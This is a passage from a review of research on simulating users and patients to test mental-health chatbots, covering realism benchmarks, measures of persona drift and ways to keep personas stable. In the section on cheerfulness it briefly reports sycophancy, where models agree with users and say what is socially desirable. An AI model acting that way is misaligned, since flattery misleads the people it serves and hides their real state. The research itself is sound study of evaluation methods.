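VERA-MH's developers revised its simulated users because they seemed too direct, but real chatbot users may be more direct than the patients clinicians see, so some of that directness may have been realistic. However, a user can type a curt six-word message and still hide suicidal thoughts. The developers could therefore have been right about how readily users disclose such thoughts, even if clinicians' expectations about style were misleading.

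Belli and colleagues (2026) warn against drawing conclusions from their realism ratings, because it is unclear what the simulated conversations should resemble. They suggest a separate study to define realism and decide what to compare the conversations with and who should judge them. People who have turned to a chatbot in a crisis would be obvious candidates as raters, as would clinicians who have first read many real chatbot conversations. Mixing some of those real conversations in with the simulated ones would also provide a human baseline for the scores.

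## How simulated conversations differ from real ones

Several research teams have taken the same measurements from simulated and real conversations, because ratings of single transcripts cannot show how simulated patients differ from real ones as a group. They find that most simulated users write far more than real people and are easier to help or please.

### Real and simulated patients with depression

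*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with the people seeking help in 1,398 real conversations about depression. Each real conversation comes with a profile of that person's situation, symptoms and resistance to support. The simulator received this profile as its persona card and talked to a language model playing a therapist. Each simulated conversation lasted up to 16 turns, but never longer than the real one.

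The researchers built 14 simulators by testing seven language models in each of two frameworks, which are sets of prompts and added components. Patient-ψ gives the simulator a cognitive model of the patient, linking the patient's beliefs to their emotions and behaviour. Roleplay-doh gives it rules based on experts' feedback, then checks each draft against them and rewrites it if necessary. The researchers compared the simulators with the real patients on five dimensions.

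| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Narrative stage | Whether a message dwells on a problem, starts to reflect on it, shows change or is filler |
| Emotion | The main emotion in a message, from a list of eight, or neutral |
| Vocabulary | How many words a patient typically writes before repetition cuts the share of distinct words to 72% |
| Length | Words per message and per sentence |
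| Signs of depression | Absolute words ("never"), gloomy words ("helpless") and hesitations ("um") |

A language model labelled the narrative stages and emotions, and the other three dimensions come from counting words.

### How the emotion score works

At each turn, the researchers pool the messages of all the patients and work out what share expresses each emotion. They do this once for the real patients and once for the simulated ones, then measure how far apart the two sets of shares are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

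$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e P_e \log_2 \frac{P_e}{M_e} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_e Q_e \log_2 \frac{Q_e}{M_e}$$

$P_e$ is the share of real messages with emotion $e$, $Q_e$ is the same share for simulated messages, and $M_e$ is the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the two groups have no emotion in common.

An invented example with only two kinds of emotion and three turns shows the calculation.

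| Turn | Real patients (negative / positive) | Simulated patients (negative / positive) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 70% / 30% | 30% / 70% | 0.12 |
| 9 | 60% / 40% | 10% / 90% | 0.21 |

At turn 5, the average of the two groups is 50% negative and 50% positive. The sum for the real patients is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12. The sum for the simulated patients is the same, so the divergence is also 0.12. The average divergence over the three turns is 0.11. PSI-Bench multiplies this by 100 and subtracts the result from 100, which gives a similarity of 89.

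The measure pools patients at each turn, so it doesn't track how each patient's emotions change. If half the real patients stayed sad throughout and the other half stayed hopeful, a group of simulated patients who switched between sadness and hope at every turn could get a perfect score.

### Long messages and quick recoveries

Real patients wrote 18 words per message on average. The simulators' averages ranged from 64 to 319.

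The simulated patients also recovered much faster. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the real patients were still dwelling on a problem, while the simulated patients began to move on around the third turn. Fear and sadness dominated the simulated patients' first messages, but by about the fifth turn trust, joy and anticipation were replacing them. Real patients' emotions changed more gradually. At any given turn, a quarter to a half of the real patients expressed no clear emotion, whereas the simulated patients almost always expressed one.

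A persona that recovers quickly could make a chatbot look safer than it is. If the persona feels hopeful by the fifth message, the tester doesn't learn how the chatbot would treat someone who is still hopeless in the fifteenth.

However, the therapist may have caused some of these differences. The real patients talked to a person, while the simulated ones talked to a language model that often asked two or three questions at once, including questions about small moments of relief. Such questions encourage long and hopeful answers. All 14 simulators had the same therapist, so this should matter less when comparing them with each other, but it makes the gap between simulated and real patients harder to interpret. Researchers could separate the therapist's effect from the simulator's by having simulators answer messages that real counsellors wrote.

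Vocabulary scores varied less between simulated patients than between real ones, with a standard deviation of 7 to 10 compared with 24. Part of this difference is probably noise caused by the real patients' shorter messages. The score averages over stretches of text that are about 66 words long for a typical real patient. Ten real messages of 18 words contain fewer than three such stretches, while ten simulated messages of 100 words contain about ten, so the average is much steadier for simulated patients. Still, the result fits the low variety that *The Average Patient* found in questionnaire answers.

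Simulated patients showed at least one sign of depression in 50–93% of their messages, compared with 34% for real patients. But the simulated messages were so long that they contained fewer signs per word. Hesitations made up almost half of the real patients' signs of depression, but some of the real conversations are transcripts of speech, so designers of typed-chat simulators should not try to match that figure.

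### The framework mattered more than model size

Patient-ψ scored higher than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models, and its average across all seven was 8.5 points higher out of 100. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss outscored the 120-billion version in both frameworks, and the best simulator used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Hoang and colleagues suggest that larger models are too coherent and self-aware, which makes their simulated patients sound like therapists.

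The results do not show exactly why Patient-ψ did better, but there are two plausible reasons. Roleplay-doh's rewriting may make simulated patients wordier, since its messages were longer than Patient-ψ's with five of the seven models. With the larger gpt-oss, Roleplay-doh's messages averaged 319 words and Patient-ψ's averaged 121. Patient-ψ also had extra information, because a language model had extracted its cognitive models from the same real conversations used for comparison.

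Hoang and colleagues' scores do not support their further conclusion that the framework matters more than the choice of language model. The best and worst models were 15 points apart in Patient-ψ and 23 points apart in Roleplay-doh. Much of this spread comes from the vocabulary score, which ranged from 0 to 73. Without it, GPT-4.1 mini in Patient-ψ would rise from eighth place to fourth, and Patient-ψ would score higher than Roleplay-doh with all seven models, though barely with one.

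### A check with 20 experts

Twenty people who work in mental health or related care, mostly psychologists and social workers, read a profile and the real conversation, then chose which of two simulated conversations sounded more like a real patient. The majority's choices matched PSI-Bench's ranking 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

This was a fairly easy test because the two simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in a ranking of 14. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.43). They also saw only the first three patient messages, so their choices could not confirm that simulated patients recover too quickly around the fifth message. Better support for that finding comes from a separate task, in which the experts labelled individual messages. The language model's labels matched the expert majority's on 87% of messages for emotion (positive, negative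 or neutral) and on 80% for narrative stage.

The experts also noticed a kind of error that PSI-Bench misses, because none of its five dimensions measures whether a patient's story matches the profile. One profile described a person in an emotionally abusive home who feared losing custody of their children. One of the simulated patients instead talked about emails and meetings in a busy new job, and the experts rejected that patient.

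### Simulated chatbot users are easier to please

People may write differently to a chatbot than to a counsellor. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore collected about 1,000 real chatbot conversations for *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. The conversations covered 16 subjects, and 62 of them were about mental health. A language model summarised the user's task in each conversation, such as writing a CV for an accounts assistant. Simulated users then worked on the same tasks with GPT-4o mini.

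Six of the seven simulators were ordinary models with a prompt. Three of these played "a human user", and the other three played a persona written for the task, such as an adult just diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The seventh, UserLM, is a model trained on real users' messages. The last two columns below give the distance from real users, where 0 means the same pattern.

| Simulator | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback to the chatbot | Distance in personal details revealed |
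|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini, general persona | 418 | 45 | 50 |
| GPT-4o mini, task persona | 524 | 45 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2, general persona | 659 | 28 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 2,102 | 27 | 92 |
| Gemma 3, general persona | 309 | 28 | 58 |
| Gemma 3, task persona | 412 | 25 | 89 |

The prompted users praised the chatbot much more than real users did. They said more about their relationships, past and plans, and most wrote text that was easier to read. Those played by GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 made less than a third as many language errors as real users. Users like these are easier for a chatbot to handle because it rarely has to ask for missing information or respond to a complaint.

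With all three models, simulated users revealed personal details less realistically when given the task persona than when given the general persona. This could be a bigger problem in clinical tests, because their persona cards usually contain far more personal information than a one-line persona. A simulator may mention every fact on the card, including a divorce or a job that a real user might never bring up.

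UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but the comparison favoured it. Its training data came from a public collection that also supplied some of the test conversations. Following its developers' advice, the researchers regenerated any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, so some of its brevity came from this rule.

UserLM also had weaknesses that matter for simulating distress. Real users expressed sadness more often in some subjects than in others, and UserLM reproduced such emotional differences less well than any of the prompted models. Its vocabulary was much narrower than real users'.

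### Replaying real sessions

Even if simulated users resemble real ones as a group, individual simulated users may still behave unrealistically. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using 351 real sessions in which people asked AI agents to make things such as websites, games and logos. A profile of each session records what the user wanted, their firm requirements, how they wrote and what made them accept or reject the work. The simulator then uses the profile to play that user with another agent.

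In a replay, the new agent may act differently from the original one, so the simulated user's messages should not simply repeat the original user's. Judge models check whether the simulated user keeps the original user's goal and requirements, writes in a similar style and judges the work by the same standards. In one replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries as the topic of a YouTube channel, although the original user had chosen alternate history. The replay got full marks on two earlier measures because the user was still building a channel, but the judge models recorded a major change of goal.

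Simulated users also accepted work too easily. One asked two agents for a channel name, description, logo and banner. The first agent produced the image files, and the second only wrote prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A persona in a mental health test could also thank the chatbot equally for a specific safety plan and a vague word of comfort. The tester would then not see what the chatbot does when a dissatisfied user asks again.

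Zhou and colleagues tested whether existing measures detect such problems by creating ten faults, including changed goals, early endings and approval of broken work. Three of the four earlier sets of measures each detected five or six faults, and the fourth detected none. Zhou and colleagues' new set detected all ten, but they also designed the faults.

Faults are much easier to detect across a group of conversations than in a single one. When the researchers set a cut-off that let through only 5% of replays with faults in the user's goal, requirements or character, their best measure kept 10% of the sound simulated replays. Two faults can also cancel out in the group scores: the unaltered simulator wrote more messages than real users, so ending its conversations too early made some of its scores more realistic.

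None of the six simulators was best on every measure. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users most closely as a group, scoring 87 out of 100, and scored 83 for fidelity to individual users. MIMESIS-9B, a trained user simulator, scored 82 for the group but only 61 for individuals. A third simulator was better than either at ranking nine agents in the order implied by real users' reactions, so the simulator most like real users as a group did not give the most accurate ranking.

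### Measuring writing style without a judge model

Style is easier to measure than goals, because a program can count features of the text. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of a card for each of eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a busy multitasker. One version described the customer with adjectives and example phrases. The other set a level from "none" to "high" for features such as questions, hedging and capital letters, and added rules against sounding like an assistant.

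The researchers used two measures. The first compares short sequences of letters to estimate how often two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. The second, Kendall's tau, shows whether personas whose cards give a higher level of a feature use that feature more. It ranges from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order).

With the adjective cards, the ten models scored between 0.40 and 0.57 on the first measure, where 0.5 is chance, so the program could barely distinguish the anxious customer from the busy one. The detailed cards raised the scores of six models to between 0.59 and 0.67. GPT-5 mini's tau rose from 0.15 to 0.57. The three Gemini configurations and Gemma hardly changed.

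When the researchers removed the rules against sounding like an assistant, GPT-5 mini still followed the specified levels much better than it did with adjectives, but its personas became hard to tell apart again. Testers who want distinct users may therefore need both kinds of instruction.

Konnelly and colleagues did not compare the simulated customers with real ones, so their measures show only how closely the models followed the card. They also noticed that the models followed the instructions mechanically, for example by repeating "Thank you so much!" to sound polite. Testers with access to real conversations could first measure these features in them, then use the results to set the levels on the cards. They would still need people to read the transcripts, because a simulator can use "um" at the right rate but in the wrong places.

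### When readers are right 55% of the time

Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot. Patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, so the researchers built a simulator that sets the patient's medical details, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately. When 15 people tried to tell its conversations from real ones, they were right only 55% of the time.

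This is encouraging, particularly because the real people were talking to a chatbot. But readers can score near chance even when the two groups differ in important ways. Suppose 20% of real users hold back a serious symptom until late in the conversation and 30% of simulated users do. A reader who labelled every conversation with a late disclosure as simulated, and all others as real, would be right about 80% of the real conversations and 30% of the simulated ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would be 55%, even though the simulator produced 1.5 times as many of these users as it should.

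Separate controls for content and style are useful whatever the readers' score, because they let a tester give two patients the same illness and change only how they write. Matos and colleagues used five personas to test how well four language models judged the urgency of 1,164 clinician-graded cases. They found that communication style could significantly change the result.

### Which real people are in the data

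All these comparisons depend on which real conversations they use. About two-thirds of the real conversations in PSI-Bench are chats in which one crowdworker seeks emotional support and another gives it. The rest are counselling transcripts, some from sessions that demonstrate an interviewing technique. None of these people were talking to a chatbot, and someone in a published counselling video may speak more carefully than someone typing alone.

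PSI-Bench took its conversations and profiles from a collection that Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) assembled in *Eeyore* to train a depression simulator. Inclusion did not require a diagnosis. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each counselling transcript showed at least one core feature of depression, and relied on existing labels for the crowdworkers' chats. They then rebalanced the collection because moderate and severe cases were too common. Testers therefore cannot use its mix of severity to estimate how many chatbot users are severely depressed.

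Public chatbot logs have different gaps. Liu, Yun and colleagues left out conversations that one of their two sources had marked as toxic, which may have removed some of the most distressed users. They also required at least four turns on a single task, which excluded users who gave up sooner. They acknowledge that their logs may not represent how people use chatbots now.

The best reference data are the chat logs held by companies and organisations that run chatbots, but privacy makes these hard to share. The local experts behind *SIM-UT* could compare simulated conversations with their own users' messages over several rounds, but outsiders cannot easily repeat that check. Instead of releasing transcripts, operators could publish summary figures such as message lengths and the share of users expressing each emotion at each turn, which are nearly all that PSI-Bench's calculations need.

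Testers could also publish figures for two separate groups of real users. Any two groups of people would differ somewhat, so a simulator's distance from real users is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart real groups are. Comparing PSI-Bench's crowdworkers with its counselling clients would be a simple start.

### When the card contains the conversation

Another problem arises when researchers write the card from the same transcript they later use for comparison. In *Eeyore*, GPT-4o inferred about 20 traits from each conversation. Experts accepted 85% of the traits they checked, but more than half of those were reasonable inferences that the person had not directly stated. A simulator may then state in its first message something the real person only hinted at.

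The card can also reveal too early how the conversation develops. One profile states that the client plans to take pills, but that part of her is unsure and doesn't want to hurt her family. A real counsellor might need ten questions to learn this, while the simulator has this information from the start. If it mentions both facts early, its content will match the real patient's well even though the timing is wrong. The profiles in Zhou and colleagues' replays have a similar problem, because they draw on the whole session and include the conditions under which the user stopped.

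Researchers can reduce this leak by writing the card from other information, such as an intake form or an earlier conversation with the same person. If they have only one transcript, they can write the card from its opening and compare the simulator's replies with the rest. The card will lack some facts that the person revealed later, so this method is better for comparing pace, emotion and style than content.

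## How personas drift during a long conversation

Persona drift is unintended movement away from the assigned persona during a conversation. A simulator with a good persona card and a convincing first message may still behave like a different person fifteen messages later. Drift matters most in long safety tests. If the persona's symptoms fade halfway through, the chatbot has an easier user for the rest of the test.

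### Recovery, a change of subject and chance

Suppose a simulator plays a woman with severe depression. In her second message, she writes that she can't see the point of getting up. By her twelfth, she is calmly planning her week. The change could be drift, but there are other possible explanations.

A persona's mood may improve because the chatbot helped her. Real people sometimes feel better after a good conversation, and some simulators change the patient's state on purpose, as PatientAct does with its trust score. But a conversation can't change her history, such as having slept badly for the past two weeks. A tester can run the same persona card with a supportive chatbot, a cold one and one that only says "go on". A persona who cheers up equally with all three is probably drifting.

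A persona may also stop mentioning hopelessness because the subject has changed. Someone planning meals has less reason to bring it up than someone who has just answered a question about her mood. Asking the persona about her mood again would show whether the hopelessness is still there.

Finally, the difference may be chance variation between runs. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and describe a working day, 50 times for each version of the card. For personas with strong symptoms, judge models' scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on a 36-point scale. Two such descriptions picked at random would typically differ by about 3 points, even without drift. Testers therefore need to follow the same conversations from beginning to end and average over many of them.

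### Measuring drift

The simplest way to measure drift is to give the persona the same questionnaire at several points in the conversation. Researchers should give it in a copy of the conversation, because answers that stay in the simulator's context can act as extra instructions.

Observers rate only what the persona writes. They can rate each segment separately or the whole transcript so far, and this choice can change the result. Suppose three successive segments would score 18, 12 and 6 if rated separately. An observer who averages over the whole transcript would give 18, 15 and 12, so a fall of 12 points would look like a fall of 6. An observer who counts a symptom as present once it has appeared might report no fall at all. Rating segments separately avoids this problem, but each segment contains less text, so a symptom may be missing by chance. Shuffling the segments also helps, because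 the observer then doesn't know which came last.

Another approach is to look for contradictions. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge model compare each message with the card and with every earlier message:

$$C_{\text{card}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{messages}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

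Here $P$ is the card, $r_t$ is the persona's message number $t$, and $T$ is the number of messages. $J$ is 1 if the judge model finds the two texts consistent and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a message scores 0 if it contradicts any earlier message. Suppose a persona says in her second message that she lives alone, but in her eighth mentions her husband in the next room. If nothing else in her ten messages conflicts, $C_{\text{messages}}$ is 8/9, or about 0.89. The comparison with the card would miss this error if the card doesn't mention her household.

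A third check by Abdulhai and colleagues compares two sets of answers to questions about the persona, one based on the card and the other on the conversation so far. If a persona with social anxiety began to look forward to big parties, the two answers to a question about crowds would no longer match.

Checks for contradictions work better for facts than for symptoms. A suicidal person can want to die and want to live within the same hour, which a judge model may count as an error. A persona's symptoms can also fade without contradiction if she mentions them less.

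Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measured drift as a distance. They asked each persona what values guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it, once before the conversation and again at set points during it. A program then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The drift at turn $t$ is

$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big)$$

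where $A_0$ is the answer before the conversation, $A_t$ is the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ gives the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a drift of 0 means no measurable change. The maximum is 2.

This measure takes little compute and needs no judge model, but it doesn't show which way the persona has moved. A woman who first said she copes by keeping busy might later say she stays in bed, or that she goes running with a friend. The two later answers could be equally far from the first, although one sounds like a relapse and the other like a recovery. The answers are also self-reports, so they have the weakness that *Stable Personas* revealed.

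### Steady answers and fading symptoms

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues compared self-reports with observer ratings in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. The personas had strong, moderate or few symptoms of ADHD, and a control condition used no persona. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, played each persona from three differently worded cards. Their conversation partner was a language model instructed to ask simple questions and offer no opinions or new ideas.

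The questionnaire was a 12-item index from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, which have matching self-report and observer forms. Scores run from 0 to 36. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the simulator filled in the self-report form, and three judge models rated the conversation so far on the observer form.

| Persona | Self-report at turns 6, 12 and 18 | Observer rating at turns 6, 12 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
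| Strong symptoms | 28.2, 28.4, 28.4 | 17.5, 15.3, 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8, 17.1, 16.8 | 13.2, 11.7, 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9, 15.2, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 |

Between turns 6 and 18, self-reports for the personas with strong symptoms rose by 0.20 points, while their observer ratings fell by 3.5 points. For personas with moderate symptoms, self-reports stayed the same and observer ratings fell by 2.4 points. Both groups lost about a fifth of their starting observer score. Chance is not a plausible explanation for these declines, because each group had about 400 conversations. Recovery is not plausible either, because the partner offered no help and ADHD does not improve over a short chat.

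By turn 18, personas with strong symptoms scored 14.0, little more than the moderate group had scored at turn 6. The gap between the two groups had shrunk from 4.3 points to 3.2. A tester comparing how a chatbot treats severe and moderate cases would find the two harder to tell apart late in a conversation.

Drift also varied by model. Personas with strong symptoms lost 5.5 points with GPT-5.1, 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 with Gemini 3 Pro. Testers therefore need to measure drift in the simulator they use.

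The study also reports that turn number accounted for only 1.3% of the variation in observer ratings. This figure can make drift look smaller than it is, because most of the variation comes from the large differences between personas with strong symptoms and those with few. In about 40% of the conversations, the persona also had almost no symptoms to lose.

### Why self-report can hide drift

The self-reports probably stayed steady because the card was still in the simulator's context, so the simulator could take its answers from the card at turn 18 as easily as at turn 6, whatever it had written in between. Personas with strong symptoms scored 29.0 on the form after a single description of a working day and 28.4 after 18 turns of conversation, so the conversation made almost no difference to their scores.

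In the control condition, which had no persona, the models scored 14.9 on the self-report form at turn 6, close to the moderate group's 16.8, but observers gave them only 1.4. If a persona with moderate symptoms had disappeared completely and left the model's ordinary behaviour, its self-report score might have fallen by only about 2 points. A tester who relies on repeated questionnaires alone could therefore miss all the drift that *Stable Personas* found.

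### How reliable the observer ratings are

Five psychologists with master's degrees checked the judge models by rating 20 texts on the observer form, without knowing which persona had produced each one. Their average ratings agreed closely with the judge models' ratings (intraclass correlation 0.95), though with so few texts the true figure could be as low as 0.57. Eight of the texts came from personas with few symptoms or from models with no persona, and including such clear cases makes high agreement easier to reach.

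All 20 texts were single descriptions of a working day. The psychologists rated no conversations, so their check does not establish that the judge models can detect a gradual change in one. Agreement among the judge models fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Part of this fall may be due to how agreement was calculated, because an intraclass correlation tends to be lower when the personas differ less, and the groups had moved closer together. Even so, the judges agreed least at turn 18, when the measured drift was greatest.

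The judge models also rated longer and longer transcripts, so the 3.5-point fall is hard to interpret. If they averaged over everything they read, the strong-symptom scores of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would correspond to about 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 for the three separate segments, and the true fall would be about 6 points. But judge models might also give lower scores to long texts, in which case some of the fall would not be drift. Researchers could test this by joining the openings of three separate conversations into one long transcript. If its score is lower than the average for the three openings, length alone is lowering the ratings.

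### When a script keeps the symptoms visible

Much the same team published a larger study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026. Five models played students talking about their school day or employees talking about work, in 3,952 conversations of nine exchanges each. After every three exchanges, judge models rated only those three, which avoided the problem of growing transcripts. The simulator filled in its self-report on a separate copy of the conversation.

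In the unscripted conversations, another model played an attentive friend who asked follow-up questions. In the scripted ones, the persona received nine fixed prompts. Three introduced situations in which ADHD often causes trouble, such as a long lecture, group work and homework, and two standard requests to explain further followed each. The table shows how scores in the school conversations changed from the first three exchanges to the last three.

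| Persona | Self-report, unscripted | Self-report, scripted | Observer rating, unscripted | Observer rating, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | +0.1 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Moderate symptoms | −0.3 | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.1 |

The conversations about work followed the same pattern. Since observer ratings fell even when each segment was rated separately, averaging over longer transcripts cannot explain the whole decline in the earlier study. The human check has the same figures as before and again covers only single descriptions, so the ratings of conversations still depend on judge models alone.

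It is less clear why the script prevented the decline. The researchers suggest that unscripted conversations may have moved on to subjects that gave the personas fewer chances to show symptoms. A scripted question about sitting through a 30-minute lecture, by contrast, gives the persona an obvious chance to describe its mind wandering. The question also reminds the simulator of its persona, so it might revive symptoms that had started to fade. The script also removed the friend's warm and attentive messages, which the simulator might otherwise have imitated. The script changed all of these things at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

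A further experiment could test whether the persona had drifted or only the subject of the conversation had changed. The researchers would leave the conversation unscripted, but after three, six and nine exchanges they would copy it and ask the lecture question in the copy. If the answers showed the same symptoms each time, only the subject had changed, but if the later answers described a more attentive student, the persona had drifted.

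When a persona's symptoms fade from its messages, the safety test has a problem, because the chatbot reacts only to what the persona writes. However, some fading may be realistic. People with ADHD don't show it in every message, and nobody in these studies rated real conversations in the same way to see how quickly symptoms normally recede. PSI-Bench made that comparison for depression and found that simulated patients cheered up much sooner than real ones. The researchers also point out that a stable persona can still be inaccurate. A script, for example, can cause the opposite error by keeping symptoms more visible than they would be in a natural conversation.

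### Does the card lose its influence?

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of drift that looked at instructions in general. The researchers had two copies of the model LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction. For example, one had to reply in French and the other had to be joyful. To test the French speaker, the researchers went back to each round, replaced its partner's message with a question about visiting London, and used a program to check the language of the answer. Across 200 pairs of instructions, the models followed their own instruction less and less and began to follow their partner's.

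Li and colleagues suspected attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier piece of text affects the next word. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model writes token $t$, the share that goes to the prompt is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

In a smaller LLaMA model, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If the model spread its attention evenly, that share would instead fall gradually as the text grew, and a card of 300 tokens would get 30% after 1,000 tokens and 3% after 10,000. Li and colleagues explain the observed pattern with a simplified mathematical model, in which a reply stays close to the text that prompted it, while messages from the other speaker bring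 in new material.

The researchers acknowledge having shown only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it fell together. To partly test whether the loss of attention caused the drift, they changed the model's calculations to give the prompt more attention. The model then followed its instructions better but became less accurate on a test of general knowledge. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since extra attention to the prompt might improve adherence even if something else had caused the drift.

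Models have improved greatly since LLaMA 2, but they still drift. In *One Battle After Another* (2026), a test of instruction-following over many turns, GPT-5 had the highest stability score, at only 66.4%. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that observer ratings of ADHD symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54 over 28 turns without correction. Repeating the whole card slowed the decline but did not stop it. This is consistent with the card losing influence, because each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply, but there could be other causes.

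### Is length enough?

If a persona weakens only because the card makes up less and less of the context, any long text should have the same effect. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that can help test this, although it studies the ordinary persona of a programming assistant, not a simulated user. Such an assistant might say it has no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat, but the same model might choose Python after hours of work on code.

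The researchers copied a real coding session at 12 points, asked each copy questions, and then discarded the copy. In the control arm, they replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and number of turns. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. They measured drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

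For 17 of the 23 models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points more than the filler did, so content had an effect beyond that of length. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the difference was present at the first measurement and did not grow. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated work had a similar effect, so the general kind of text seems to matter more than the particular history.

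The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. In the larger set, the average difference was 0.165 points with the main judge model, but its direction varied among judges from five model families. Persona tests could have the same problem, so testers should use judge models from several developers and add simple word counts like those in PSI-Bench.

Testers could adapt Ding and colleagues' control to measure how a simulated patient drifts, which the original results do not show. One copy of the simulator would get the card and a real conversation, another the card and filler of the same length, and a third only the card, and then all three would answer the same question. The third copy is necessary because if the persona weakened equally after the conversation and after the filler, the first two copies' answers would not differ.

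### Copying the other speaker

The models in the LLaMA experiment lost their own instructions and also adopted their partner's. Luo and Laban studied a related fault they call echoing, in which a simulated client takes on the other speaker's role. In one conversation, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asks an adviser for help. In the next message, the client suggests that the adviser make a budget, and later offers the adviser emotional support.

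When the message history was recorded in the usual way, human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on which models played the two parts. Among the models playing the client, GPT-4o mini echoed most often. Much of the echoing seems to come from confusion about who said what, because the annotators found none once the history clearly marked each model's own messages.

Copying may also become stronger as the conversation continues. Once the client has given a little advice, that advice is part of the text that both models build on, which makes more advice likely. In a mental health test, the chatbot's messages are usually calm, organised and supportive, so a simulator that imitates them will sound less and less like someone in distress.

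### Cheerfulness and the default assistant

Training may also cause a simulator to drift from its persona. Developers train models to be helpful and pleasant, and Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the resulting cheerfulness conflicts with playing someone depressed or disagreeable. They mention simulated patients who seem cured after a single turn. Other researchers suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user and say what is socially desirable.

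Luo and Laban suggest instead that simulators return to their default role. Training gives models a lot of practice as an assistant and very little as a user, so a simulated client may start explaining and advising over a long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar view, that a model without a human partner settles into the character its training reinforced most.

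These two explanations are hard to separate with a depressed persona, since becoming more cheerful and becoming more like an assistant look much the same. A relentlessly cheerful persona would be a better test, because it should stay cheerful if training mainly pushes models towards pleasantness, but become more neutral if models return to their default. The ADHD results fit a return to the default slightly better. Observer scores for personas with strong and moderate symptoms fell towards the score of a model with no persona, and scores for personas with few symptoms rose towards it. But the rise was only 0.2 points, from a score that had little room to fall. Neither ADHD study tested the effect of training directly.

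*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that the pull towards the default is not constant. Its researchers tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about philosophy and in therapy-like conversations about the user's emotional problems.

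Those models were replying to a distressed user, not playing one, so the result applies most directly to the chatbot under test. The chatbot and the simulator may both drift in the same conversation, and each one's messages influence the other. If a persona has become cheerful by turn 15, a tester can send the chatbot's latest reply to a new copy of the simulator that has only the card. If the new copy answers with despair, that would suggest the original has drifted. If it is cheerful too, the chatbot's reply may be one that would cheer up any persona the simulator plays.

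## Ways to keep a persona stable and how well they work

Testers can reduce drift by reminding the simulator of its persona, training it to stay in character, or changing how it receives the conversation history. Each method has worked to some extent. But if a persona never changes, testers can't see how the chatbot affects its user, so they also have to decide which changes to allow.

### Three corrections and two schedules

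Leins and colleagues compared ways of reminding a simulator of its persona during a conversation. As in the earlier ADHD studies, a language model played a student with strong or moderate symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 by each speaker. Four judge models, which did not see the persona card, rated each successive block of four turns on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms that runs from 0 to 54. The researchers averaged the four models' ratings.

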